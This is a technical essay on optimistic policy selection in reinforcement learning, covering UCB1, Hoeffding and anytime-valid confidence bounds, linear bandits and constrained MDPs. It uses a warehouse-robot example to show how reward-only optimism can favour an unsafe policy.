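# Optimistic policy selection under confidence bounds, and what it costs in safety

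## The problem of choosing among uncertain policies, and the optimistic answer

Optimistic policy selection is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. The program chooses among several candidate ways of behaving, with limited data on each. Before each trial, it calculates how good each candidate could plausibly be, given the data so far, and runs the one with the highest figure. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. It dates from statistical work of the 1980s, and much of the theory of learning by trial and error is based on it.

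That theory mostly concerns reward. When a trial turns out badly, the program loses some reward, learns from it, and soon stops incurring the loss. But some trials also cause physical harm, such as when a robot hits a shelf or a patient has a toxic reaction. Where people have set a limit on such harm, an optimistic program can exceed it while learning which behaviours stay within it. The main question about using optimism outside a simulator is how much harm this involves, and how much learning speed a more careful method gives up to prevent it.

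### Exploring and exploiting

Anyone who must choose repeatedly among options of unknown quality faces a dilemma. Choosing the option that has done best so far (exploiting) works well if the record is reliable. Choosing a less familiar option (exploring) improves the record but may give a worse result. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) trace this dilemma to the fact that every decision both yields a reward now and produces the data on which later decisions depend. Their recurring example is a doctor who treats a long series of patients and sees how each one responds to the treatment she prescribed, but never how the same patient would have responded to a different one. If she could see how every patient would respond to every treatment, she could pick the treatment with the best average and would no longer face the dilemma.

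The dilemma also depends on how the data arrive. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, separate three situations. With a simulator, a program can test any action in any situation, so it needs no strategy for exploring. With a fixed archive of past records (offline learning), it cannot explore at all. In online learning, the program gathers its data by acting in the real environment, and only then does it have to balance exploring against using what it already knows. Optimism is a method for the online case. For archives, Chen and colleagues use lower confidence bounds, which rate each option by a cautious estimate. The distinction matters for safety because mistakes made online, unlike those in a simulator, can cause real damage, such as a collision in a warehouse.

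### The basic terms

An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as one shift of a warehouse robot. At each moment, the robot is in some state (its position, its load, any obstacles in its way), takes an action, and receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward per episode, which is the average over a very large number of episodes.

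A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a learning problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the online version that Chen and colleagues study, before each episode the learner uses data from all earlier episodes to pick a policy, then follows it to the end and records every state, action and reward. A *bandit* is a simpler problem with repeated choices but no changing state, so a policy is a single action. The name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms, each with its own unknown payout. In the bandit literature, "policy" can also mean the learner's whole procedure for choosing arms, but in the warehouse example that follows, the driving policies correspond to the arms.

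*Regret* measures what learning costs. It is the total reward lost, over the whole run, against always using the best allowed policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*} - V^{\pi_k} \right)$$

K is the number of episodes, V* is the value of the best allowed policy, and the last term is the value of the policy the learner used in episode k. The sum runs over every episode, so a learner that ends with an excellent policy still has high regret if it used poor ones for a long time. Foster and Rakhlin point out that in the medical example, regret reflects the treatment of all the patients, not just the quality of the final recommendation.

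The word "allowed" in that definition matters only when some policies are forbidden. *Cost* is a signal, separate from reward, that records harm. If an episode has cost 1 when there is a collision and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected cost is its chance of a collision per episode. The *safety limit* is the highest expected cost a policy may have.

### Four driving policies

Suppose a warehouse robot has four driving policies, A to D. Reward is the share of the shift's work that the robot completes. Harm is the chance of a collision per episode, which the warehouse limits to 0.10. The robot currently uses policy A. It has run each policy before, A most often and C least often.

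| Policy | Episodes so far | True reward | Reward interval | True harm | Harm interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.07 |
| B | 400 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.18 |
| C | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| D | 400 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.11 |

The learner cannot see the "true" columns, so it uses records of past episodes to compute *confidence intervals*, ranges that contain the true quantity with a stated high probability. The ends of an interval are its upper and lower bounds. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that the observed averages equal the true ones and that every interval is the average plus or minus 2/√n, where n is the number of episodes, with the lower bound for harm cut off at zero. (Real methods use somewhat more complicated widths derived from probability theory.) Four times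 as many episodes make an interval half as wide. The margin is 0.05 for A, which has 1,600 episodes, 0.10 for B, which has 400, and 0.20 for C, which has 100.

B is the best safe policy. It does more work than A or D, and its true harm of 0.08 is within the limit. C does the most work but collides in a quarter of its episodes. It has had 25 collisions in 100 episodes so far, compared with 32 in 1,600 for A.

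None of this is clear from the intervals alone. A is the only policy whose whole harm interval lies under 0.10, so it is the only one the data show to be safe. B is also safe, but its interval extends to 0.18. Even D, with a single collision per hundred episodes, has an upper bound slightly over the limit. The interval for C starts at 0.05, so 25 collisions in 100 episodes are not enough to rule out, at this confidence level, that C is acceptable.

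The example is also simpler than most real problems because it has only four policies to choose from. The robot's driving is an MDP, since it moves through many states within an episode, but the choice among four finished policies is a bandit with four arms. Ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million policies (4^10), so a learner must use each episode to learn about many policies at once.

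### The optimistic rule

Optimism here means acting as if the most favourable value inside the confidence interval were true, and pessimism means acting as if the least favourable value were true. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the optimistic rule in the form most useful for a short list of options: the learner assumes that each arm is as good as the observations permit and chooses the best arm on that assumption. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a broader version, in which the learner identifies all the environments consistent with its data and picks the most favourable. This version also applies to MDPs, where a single assumption about how the world responds affects the value of every policy.

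Optimism is a good way to learn because an option with a high upper bound is worth trying. Either its average is high, in which case it is probably a good choice, or its interval is wide, in which case the learner has not tried it much and stands to learn something.

A short argument makes this exact, provided that the intervals contain the true values. The best policy's true value is no higher than its own upper bound, which is no higher than the chosen policy's upper bound, since the learner chose the policy with the highest one. The chosen policy's true value is no lower than its lower bound. So the reward lost in one episode can never exceed the width of the chosen policy's interval. An optimistic choice can therefore be badly wrong only if its interval was wide, and trying the policy narrows the interval. As Foster and Rakhlin put it, in any round either the choice was good and the learner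 loses little, or the loss is large, which can happen only a small number of times before the learner corrects its estimates from the data.

A robot can choose only between B, which has run for 400 episodes, and D, which has run for 4. B's upper bound on reward is 0.70. D's average is 0.30, but with 4 episodes the margin is 1.00, so its upper bound is the maximum possible reward and the optimistic rule mistakenly selects D. If D's average stays at 0.30, its upper bound reaches 0.70 at 25 episodes and falls below it at the 26th, and the robot goes back to B. By then it has run D for 22 more episodes and lost 0.30 of a shift's work in each, or 6.6 shifts in total. B's upper bound also falls as B runs, and after about 70 more episodes of B the rule gives D another trial. Such returns to D are rare and eventually stop, because once D has 45 episodes its upper bound is below 0.60, and B's upper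 bound never drops that low as long as B's average stays at 0.60. The robot therefore runs D at most 41 times beyond the first 4, for a total loss of at most 12.3 shifts. Regret rates describe how such losses add up over a long run, and for simple bandits the optimistic rule comes close to the best rate that any method can reach.

When the robot applies the rule to reward alone, it compares upper bounds of 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.90 for C and 0.40 for D. It picks C, the unsafe policy.

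It will also keep picking C. Further trials narrow C's reward interval around 0.70, so its upper bound stays a little above 0.70 and B never overtakes it. The self-correction that worked on D doesn't help here, because the optimistic guess about C's reward was broadly right and the problem is C's collision rate, which the rule ignores. The expected number of collisions over the next 100 episodes is 25, compared with 10 for a policy exactly at the limit. Measuring regret in reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because C earns 0.10 more per episode than B, the best allowed policy, and so the robot appears to do better than any allowed policy could.

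The obvious fix is to consider the harm intervals too, but the principle does not specify which bound to use. C is within the limit at its lower bound of 0.05 but over it at its upper bound of 0.45. Using upper bounds would also exclude B for now.

### Greedy choice, random exploration and Thompson sampling

The simplest alternative to optimism is *greedy* choice, which always takes the option with the highest average so far. Foster and Rakhlin show how it fails with two options. One always pays 1/2, and the other is better because it pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the better option pays nothing on its only trial, so its average is zero and the learner never returns to it. The learner then loses an average of 1/4 per round. An optimistic learner would try the better option again, because one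 trial leaves its value highly uncertain.

*Random exploration* guards against this. In the standard version, ε-greedy, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy option. It never gets permanently stuck, but it also never stops trying options that the data have already shown to be poor. In the warehouse, D's upper bound on reward (0.40) is below B's lower bound (0.50), so the data already show that B does more work. With ε at 0.10, a robot would still run D about 250 times in the next 10,000 episodes and would lose the equivalent of 75 full shifts of work compared with running B. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, note that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when ε is constant, and prove that it grows far more slowly when ε shrinks over time at the right rate.

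In practice, random exploration can perform about as well as optimism. Auer and colleagues ran several methods on seven simulated bandits with two or ten arms, for 100,000 rounds each. The shrinking version of ε-greedy did best on almost all of them when tuned optimally for each problem, and a refined optimistic rule, for which they could prove no regret bound, performed comparably in most cases. But ε-greedy's results deteriorated quickly with poor tuning, and good tuning depended on the gap between the best arm and the next best, which a learner does not know beforehand. It also did worse when there were many inferior arms of very different quality, because it spread its random trials evenly over all the arms.

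*Thompson sampling*, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness more selectively. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each policy, draws one value at random from each distribution, and chooses the policy with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each policy about as often as that policy is likely to be the best, given current beliefs. Suppose the robot's belief about each reward is a bell curve around the observed average, with a standard deviation of half the interval's margin. The robot then chooses C about four times in five, B nearly all the rest of the time, and D almost never. Like optimism, Thompson sampling directs effort to policies that might still turn out best, and many theoretical guarantees for one carry over to the other.

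All of these rules lead the robot to C, the dangerous policy, if reward is their only input. Greedy choice picks it at once because 0.70 is the highest average in the table. Unlike the other rules, optimism favors the options with the least data, which are also the ones whose harm the learner knows least about.

### Where the idea came from

*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) introduced upper confidence bounds to the bandit problem and named clinical trials as a worthier application than slot machines. Its rule differs slightly from the modern one in that it tracks a leader, the option with the highest average among those with enough trials. Each round, it compares one other option with the leader and tries that option if its upper bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Lai and Robbins also proved that any method that does well on every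 problem of this kind must incur a certain minimum regret, and that their rule attains this minimum in the long run. Two years later, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* proposed a class of simpler rules based on such bounds.

The early bounds were generally hard to compute because they used the entire sequence of rewards from each arm. Auer and colleagues, building on a simplification that Agrawal published in 1995, reduced the calculation to an arm's average reward plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is tried more often. They called the rule UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") and proved a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds, whereas Lai and Robbins's result applied only as the number of rounds approached infinity. The UCB1 proof requires only that rewards stay within a known range.

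## Building confidence bounds that hold

The argument for optimism assumed that the intervals contain the true values. If they don't, an optimistic learner can abandon the best policy after a few unlucky trials and never return to it, and a robot can mistake a dangerous policy for one the data have shown to be safe. The margin UCB1 adds to an average, like the 2/√n in the warehouse example, comes from a theorem about averages of bounded quantities.

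### One average, checked once

Suppose a policy has run n times and each outcome is an independent number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the observed average lands at a distance w or more from the true mean:

$$P\left(|\hat{\mu} - \mu| \ge w\right) \le 2e^{-2nw^2}$$

To turn this into an interval, we set the right-hand side equal to p, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solve for w:

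$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

The formula holds whenever the outcomes are independent, have the same mean and lie within a known range. The warehouse example uses ln(2/p) = 8, which makes the half-width √(8/(2n)) = 2/√n. This gives p = 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.00067, so each interval has less than one chance in a thousand of missing its true value.

The robot relies on eight intervals at once, two for each policy. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Eight times 0.00067 is about 0.0054, so the probability that all eight intervals hold is at least 99.4%. This is true even if the errors are related, for example because hurried shifts both finish more work and cause more collisions.

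Adding policies widens the intervals only slightly, because their width depends on the number of policies, p, through a logarithm. With a million policies and two million intervals, the same overall guarantee requires intervals only about 60% wider.

### Checking after every episode

Hoeffding's guarantee applies to a number of episodes fixed in advance. If a learner recalculates an interval after every episode, each recalculation is another chance for the interval to exclude the true mean. If this continues forever, an interval of width proportional to 1/√n will eventually exclude it. The learner worsens the problem by no longer running policies that look bad, which makes the number of trials behind each average depend on the results.

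Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured how repeated checks affect a test's error rate. They simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which people chose between two political candidates at random, so no attribute had any effect. They ran an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the test falsely reported an effect of one attribute at some point. A test designed for continuous monitoring kept its error rate below 5%.

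Such tests are based on a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with a stated probability all contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference from an ordinary interval as one of word order. An ordinary interval means that "at any time t, the interval is right with probability 95%", whereas a confidence sequence means that "with probability 95%, the interval is right at all times t". Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

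If the learner knows how many times it will look, it can split the failure chance evenly among the looks, although *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on online experiments, notes that this becomes very conservative when there are many. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple construction that needs no end date. It allots the nth look a failure chance of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

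and uses this in Hoeffding's formula in place of p. Over all n, these chances add up to exactly δ, so the union bound covers an unlimited number of looks. The allotment for each look shrinks, but again only inside a logarithm.

In the warehouse, with δ at 0.00067 for each interval, the margin for A grows from 0.05 to about 0.085, for B and D from 0.10 to 0.16, and for C from 0.20 to 0.30. A's upper bound on harm is then 0.105, slightly over the limit. With these intervals, we can no longer conclude from the data that any policy is safe, including the one the robot has run 1,600 times.

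Tighter constructions recover most of this loss. One treats the data as a series of bets. For each candidate collision rate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each episode at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. If m is the true rate, no strategy makes money on average, and by *Ville's inequality* the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the capital reaches that level, m is implausible and the learner rules it out. The remaining rates form the interval. Asiaee used bounds of this kind to test claims about the inner workings of neural networks, and they reduced the resources needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding version.

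A gambler who believes the collision rate is q multiplies their capital by q/m after a collision and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) after a clean episode. The last column of the table averages that capital over all values of q.

| Policy | Average harm | One look, 2/√n | All times, Hoeffding | All times, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.105 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 to 0.18 | 0 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
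| C | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.55 | 0.098 to 0.46 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.06 |

The betting intervals are narrower because outcomes that are nearly always zero vary little, which Hoeffding's formula doesn't take into account. They again show that A is safe, and they show that D is safe too. They leave B and C undecided, though C only narrowly. The simple 2/√n intervals give the same result for every policy except D, so the example still uses them.

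### Bounds for a whole list of policies

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, combines these tools for a learner that compares m policies. It builds a confidence sequence for each policy with a failure chance of α/m, so that by the union bound all of them hold at all times with probability of at least 1 − α. (A learner can then safely drop any policy whose upper bound falls below another's lower bound.) Under a condition that keeps the data from becoming ever more erratic, the widths shrink in proportion to

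$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln \ln t + \ln m}{t}}$$

where t is the number of observations. The price of permanent validity is the term ln ln t, which is about 2.2 after ten thousand observations and 2.6 after a million.

The method can also evaluate a policy that nobody has run, using records that another policy produced. It weights each record by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. If the old policy turned left 20% of the time and the new one always turns left, each left turn gets a weight of five and every other record gets a weight of zero.

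This requires the old policy to have taken every action that the new one might take. Molitor notes that optimistic rules can violate this condition, since they often choose one action with certainty and give the others zero probability. An optimistic learner therefore needs another way to learn about policies it hasn't tried.

### One trial, many actions

The usual way to learn about one action from trials of others is to assume that actions resemble each other. In a *linear bandit*, d numbers called features, such as the speed and load of a robot's trip, describe each action x. The expected reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Every trial provides information about these weights, and therefore about other actions.

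The learner estimates the weights by *regularised least squares*. It looks for the weights θ that best fit the observed rewards, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat{\theta}_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} Y_s x_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^{\top}$$

Y_s is the reward in round s, x_s is the action, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The matrix V_t measures how much the learner has explored each direction of the feature space.

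Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around this estimate, in every round at once, with probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$\sqrt{(\theta - \hat{\theta}_t)^{\top} V_t\, (\theta - \hat{\theta}_t)} \;\le\; \beta_t = R\sqrt{d \ln\left(\frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}\right)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S$$

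In the radius β_t:

- R is the scale of the noise, whose tails may be no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation R. If the noise always lies within an interval of length 1, R is 0.5.
- d is the number of features. This short form of the radius requires at least two.
- t − 1 is the number of rounds so far.
- L is the greatest possible length of an action's feature vector.
- S is the greatest possible length of the true weight vector. The last term allows for the bias that the penalty λ introduces.

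The confidence ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has explored often and wide in others. For any action x, the interval for its expected reward is the estimate plus or minus β_t √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x). The factor β_t grows slowly with time, and the square root shrinks as the learner tries actions similar to x.

Suppose a robot runs 100 trips at full speed with no load, features (1, 0), and 100 at the lowest speed setting with a full load, features (0, 1). With λ, L and S at 1, R at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, β is about 3.2. Every combination of speed and load with a feature vector no longer than 1 then has a margin of 0.32 or less, however many such combinations there are. If the robot had made only the first 100 trips, the margin for slow, fully loaded trips would not have shrunk.

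The learner picks each action based on earlier results, so the data are not independent, and the proof had to account for this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that several earlier papers made errors by overlooking this dependence. Their inequality covers any way of choosing actions based on past results, and it holds for all rounds without a union bound over time.

The same method also bounds harm. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), reward and harm depend on the same unknown weights, so a single ellipsoid covers both. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives reward and each kind of harm their own weights and splits the failure probability among the ellipsoids. Its example is a drug cocktail that can affect several organs in different ways.

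### From errors in a model to the value of a policy

In an MDP, the learner can reuse experience in another way, because policies that differ in some states may agree in others. Whatever the robot learns about one junction applies to every policy that passes through it, so the learner builds a model of the environment and uses it to derive bounds on the policies.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show the steps. For each state s, action a and step h of the episode, the learner counts its past visits, N. It averages the rewards and costs from those visits and records how often each next state followed. Each estimate then gets a margin of

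$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}, \qquad Z = \ln\left(\frac{16\,|\mathcal{S}|^2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H K}{\delta}\right)$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. The large number inside the logarithm comes from a union bound over all the estimates.

The harder part is to combine many small errors into one bound on a whole policy. An error in a transition probability is an error about where the robot will go, and its effect depends on what happens there. Suppose a policy turns left at a junction, and this led into a crowded aisle in 40 of 400 cases. Suppose also that the chance of a collision is known to be 0.50 in the crowded aisle and 0.01 elsewhere. The estimated chance of a collision is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.059. But with a margin of 2/√400, the probability of entering the crowded aisle could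 be as high as 0.20, which would raise the chance of a collision to 0.108. Uncertainty about where the robot goes can therefore push the bound for a policy over the safety limit even when the collision rates are exact.

There are two ways to do this calculation for a whole MDP. One is to keep all models that fit the data and find the most favourable, or the least favourable for a cautious estimate. In the least favourable model, the chance of the crowded aisle at the junction is 0.20. The other is to keep only the estimated model and add a bonus to the reward or cost of each uncertain step. At the junction, the right bonus is the margin of 0.10 times the difference in collision rates, 0.49, which is 0.049. Adding this to the estimate of 0.059 gives 0.108 again.

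*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the first approach to Jaksch and colleagues (2010), among others, and the second to papers from 2017, including one by Azar and colleagues. The first is easier to justify but harder to compute, because the learner must search over models and policies together. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that every method of the first kind has an equivalent of the second kind, so a learner can often use the easier calculation and keep the guarantee.

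When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the bonus must cover the worst-case error in estimating them. To estimate harm cautiously, Liu and colleagues add (1 + H|S|)β to the cost of each step. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The other term, H|S|β, covers the transitions, since each of the |S| probabilities may be off by β, and each such error can change the remaining cost by up to Hβ.

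This can be extremely loose. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps per episode and a δ of 0.01, and the robot has visited a particular state and action at the same step in all of 10,000 episodes. The margin β is about 0.05, but the bonus is about 2.5. Since the cost of a step can never exceed 1, the bound is correct but gives no information about that cost. Bonuses that account for how much the outcomes vary are tighter, but the theory still requires larger bonuses than engineers can use in practice, so they are constantly tempted to use smaller ones.

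### How bounds fail

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions, and an interval looks equally precise when they are false.

The model may have the wrong form. Suppose a robot collides in 2% of trips at a fifth of full speed, 4% at two fifths and 6% at three fifths. A linear model fits these rates perfectly and predicts 10% at full speed, with an interval that narrows as slow trips accumulate. If the robot can't brake in time at full speed and the true rate there is 40%, slow trips won't reveal the error, however many are run. The sign of this failure is that the observed average for an action falls outside the model's interval for that action. Someone has to run fast trips to detect it, preferably in a simulator or an empty hall.

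Conditions may also drift, but Molitor's method and the other bounds above assume that each policy's value stays constant. Say the warehouse becomes busier and A's collision rate rises from 0.02 to 0.15. After 100 more episodes and 15 more collisions, A's overall average is still under 0.03 and its upper bound, on the 2/√n formula, is 0.076. The robot continues to treat A as safe for about 660 episodes after the change, with 99 expected collisions. Comparing recent episodes with older ones would reveal the problem much sooner, since 15 collisions in 100 episodes is far more than the 2 expected at the old rate. The usual remedy is to discard old data, which widens the intervals.

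Bounds can also fail when average conditions stay the same but errors come in runs, as when a wet floor affects every trip for a day. A hundred trips on five such days may contain little more information than five independent ones. Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, handle this in the linear case, provided the dependence fades with time. They widen the confidence ellipsoid and make the learner ignore its most recent rounds when choosing an action. They point out that ignoring recent rounds is the opposite of the remedy for drift, which relies on recent data. An engineer who sees a cluster of collisions therefore has to work out whether it reflects drift or dependent errors before changing the method.

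Heavy tails cause trouble when outcomes have no useful upper limit. Counting collisions as 0 or 1 avoids this, but a warehouse operator might prefer to measure harm in repair costs. If one episode in 1,000 causes $100,000 of damage and the rest cause none, the expected cost is $100 per episode, but there is a 61% chance of seeing no damage in the first 500 episodes. The typical sign of a heavy tail is an average that jumps when a single result arrives. Hoeffding's formula still works if the engineer puts a firm cap on the damage, but a cap of $100,000 makes the interval very wide.

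Rare harms can be underestimated even when every assumption holds. If the true collision rate were 3%, 100 episodes would still pass without a collision about one time in twenty, so a clean record of that length leaves a rate near 3% plausible. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes. The textbook interval that estimates its width from the spread of the data fails badly here, because 100 identical zeros have no spread, so its width is zero. The results give no warning of this before the first collision, so the only safeguard is to check the number of episodes.

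Finally, because wide bounds make a learner explore for a long time, programmers often shrink the intervals by a factor that speeds up learning in tests. Halving the 2/√n margin reduces ln(2/p) from 8 to 2, which raises the guaranteed limit on each interval's failure chance from 0.00067 to 0.27. For eight intervals, the union bound then exceeds 1, so it gives no joint guarantee. The shrunken intervals may still work, since Hoeffding's formula is often loose, and a miss may do little harm when only reward is at stake. Under a safety limit, the programmer needs evidence that the intervals work, which can come from counting misses in a simulator with known true values. Bounds based on disagreement among several neural networks generally have no theoretical guarantee, so they need such counts from the start.

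## Selecting the policy with the highest upper bound

Once a learner has upper bounds that hold, the optimistic rule takes three steps:

1. From all the data so far, compute an upper bound on the value of each policy.
2. Run the policy with the highest bound for one episode.
3. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

For a short list of policies, the learner can easily compute every upper bound and pick the policy with the highest. When there are too many policies to list, it has to find that policy without computing all the other bounds. The methods for bandits, linear bandits and MDPs differ mainly in how they do this.

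### UCB1 and its proof

UCB1 runs each policy once. After that, in round t, it picks the policy with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_i(t) = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

The first term is the average reward of policy i so far, and n_i is the number of times the learner has run it. The ln t term makes the margin grow slowly while a policy is not being run, so the learner never permanently stops running any policy.

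Suppose the learner picks a policy whose true reward is lower than the best policy's by a gap g. Auer and colleagues show that at least one of three things must then be true:

- The best policy's average is too low by at least its margin.
- The chosen policy's average is too high by at least its margin.
- The chosen policy's interval, which is two margins wide, is wider than g.

If the first two are false, the best policy's index is above its true reward, and the chosen policy's index exceeds its true reward by less than twice its margin. The chosen policy can then have the higher index only if twice its margin is greater than the gap between the two policies' true rewards.

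The first two cases are rare. For given numbers of trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of each to 1/t⁴. The numbers of trials depend on earlier results, so the proof adds up these chances over every possible pair of numbers, of which there are at most t² in round t. The total over all rounds is at most π²/3, or about 3.3 mistaken choices. The third case ends once the policy has had 8 ln T/g² trials, where T is the total number of rounds. The expected number of trials of an inferior policy is therefore at most

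$$\frac{8 \ln T}{g^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

Each trial of the policy adds g to the regret, for a total of about 8 ln T/g. A policy that is nearly as good as the best takes many trials to rule out, but each trial adds little regret.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with no records, ignores collisions and follows UCB1 for 10,000 episodes. Policy C is then the best, with a reward of 0.70.

| Policy | Gap to C | Limit on expected trials | Likely trials | Shifts of work lost | Expected collisions |
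|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1,846 | 305 | 61 | 6 |
| B | 0.10 | 7,373 | 865 | 87 | 69 |
| C | 0 | none | 8,740 | 0 | 2,185 |
| D | 0.40 | 465 | 90 | 36 | 1 |

The likely figures are again based on the assumption that observed averages equal the true ones. Each trial then goes to the policy with the highest index and lowers that index, so all four indexes stay nearly level and end close to 0.75.

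With UCB1, the robot loses about 184 shifts of work compared with always running C, whereas choosing at random would lose 1,750. But UCB1 leads to about 2,260 collisions. Random choice would lead to about 900, because it would run C in only a quarter of the episodes, and a policy exactly at the safety limit would lead to 1,000. When the most rewarding policy is dangerous, a more efficient learner does more harm because it runs that policy more often.

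The theorem's limits are much higher than the likely figures. At 10,000 episodes, they are too high to rule out the robot running inferior policies almost all the time, and they become informative only in longer runs. Over a million episodes, the expected number of trials of the three inferior policies combined is at most about 14,500, or 1.5% of the total.

Part of this looseness comes from the constant 8. Auer and colleagues also describe UCB2, a more complicated rule that runs its chosen policy for increasingly long stretches and brings the constant close to 1/2. For B, this reduces the main term from 800 ln T to about 50 ln T. If each shift either completely succeeded or failed, the Lai and Robbins lower bound would be about 44 ln T, leaving little room for further improvement.

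These limits depend on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know and which may be tiny. We can get a bound that holds for any gaps by dividing the m policies into two groups at some gap g₀. The policies with smaller gaps add at most g₀T to the regret in total, and the others add at most about 8m ln T/g₀. Choosing g₀ to make the two amounts equal gives a regret bound of order √(mT ln T). Every method has regret of at least order √(mT) on some problem.

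### Linear bandits: choosing the action and the weights together

When there are thousands of possible actions, √(mT) is too much regret. Linear bandits avoid this because all actions share a few unknown weights. The optimistic algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, known as OFUL, searches over the actions and the weights in the confidence ellipsoid at the same time:

$$(x_t, \tilde{\theta}_t) = \arg\max_{x,\; \theta \in \text{ellipsoid}} x^{\top}\theta$$

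The algorithm takes the action x_t and discards the optimistic weights. For a finite list of actions, this is the same as choosing the action with the highest index, where an action's index is its estimated reward plus the margin β_t √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) from the ellipsoid.

The robot from the earlier example has made 100 trips at full speed with no load and none at low speed with a full load. Suppose the fast trips earn 0.6 on average and the slow ones would earn 0.2. The upper bound is about 0.91 for fast trips and about 3.1 for slow trips, because the ellipsoid is still very long in the direction of slow trips. The robot therefore tries a slow trip. If the observed averages stay at their true values, it makes 19 slow trips before their upper bound falls below that of fast trips.

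Ignoring logarithms, the regret of OFUL over T rounds is of order d√T, where d is the number of features. The loss in any round is at most two margins, and each margin is the product of β_t, which is of order √d, and a second factor that measures uncertainty. The squares of this second factor add up to only about d ln T over the T rounds, because each trial in a direction reduces the uncertainty of later trials in that direction. The sum of T numbers whose squares add up to d ln T is at most √(dT ln T), and multiplying this by √d gives d√T, again ignoring logarithms. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so a robot with two features has the same bound for ten kinds of trip as for a million.

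*A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) recovers this bound from a broader scheme that also includes versions of Thompson sampling. The paper proposes Sieved Greedy, which takes the action with the best estimate more often than OFUL does. Sieved Greedy has similar theoretical guarantees to OFUL and performs better in experiments, so OFUL seems to explore more than it needs to in practice.

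### MDPs: three ways to plan optimistically

The three main methods for MDPs differ in how they represent the learner's uncertainty about the environment.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave a formal justification for optimism in MDPs, which earlier researchers had used as a rule of thumb. The algorithm labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. In its model, every unknown pair, even a dangerous one, leads to an imaginary state where all actions earn the maximum reward. The learner follows the best policy in this model. If the policy stays among known pairs, the model is accurate and the policy is close to optimal. Otherwise, the learner soon reaches an unknown pair and collects data on it. After enough visits, the pair becomes known and the model uses the observed transition frequencies instead of the imaginary transition.

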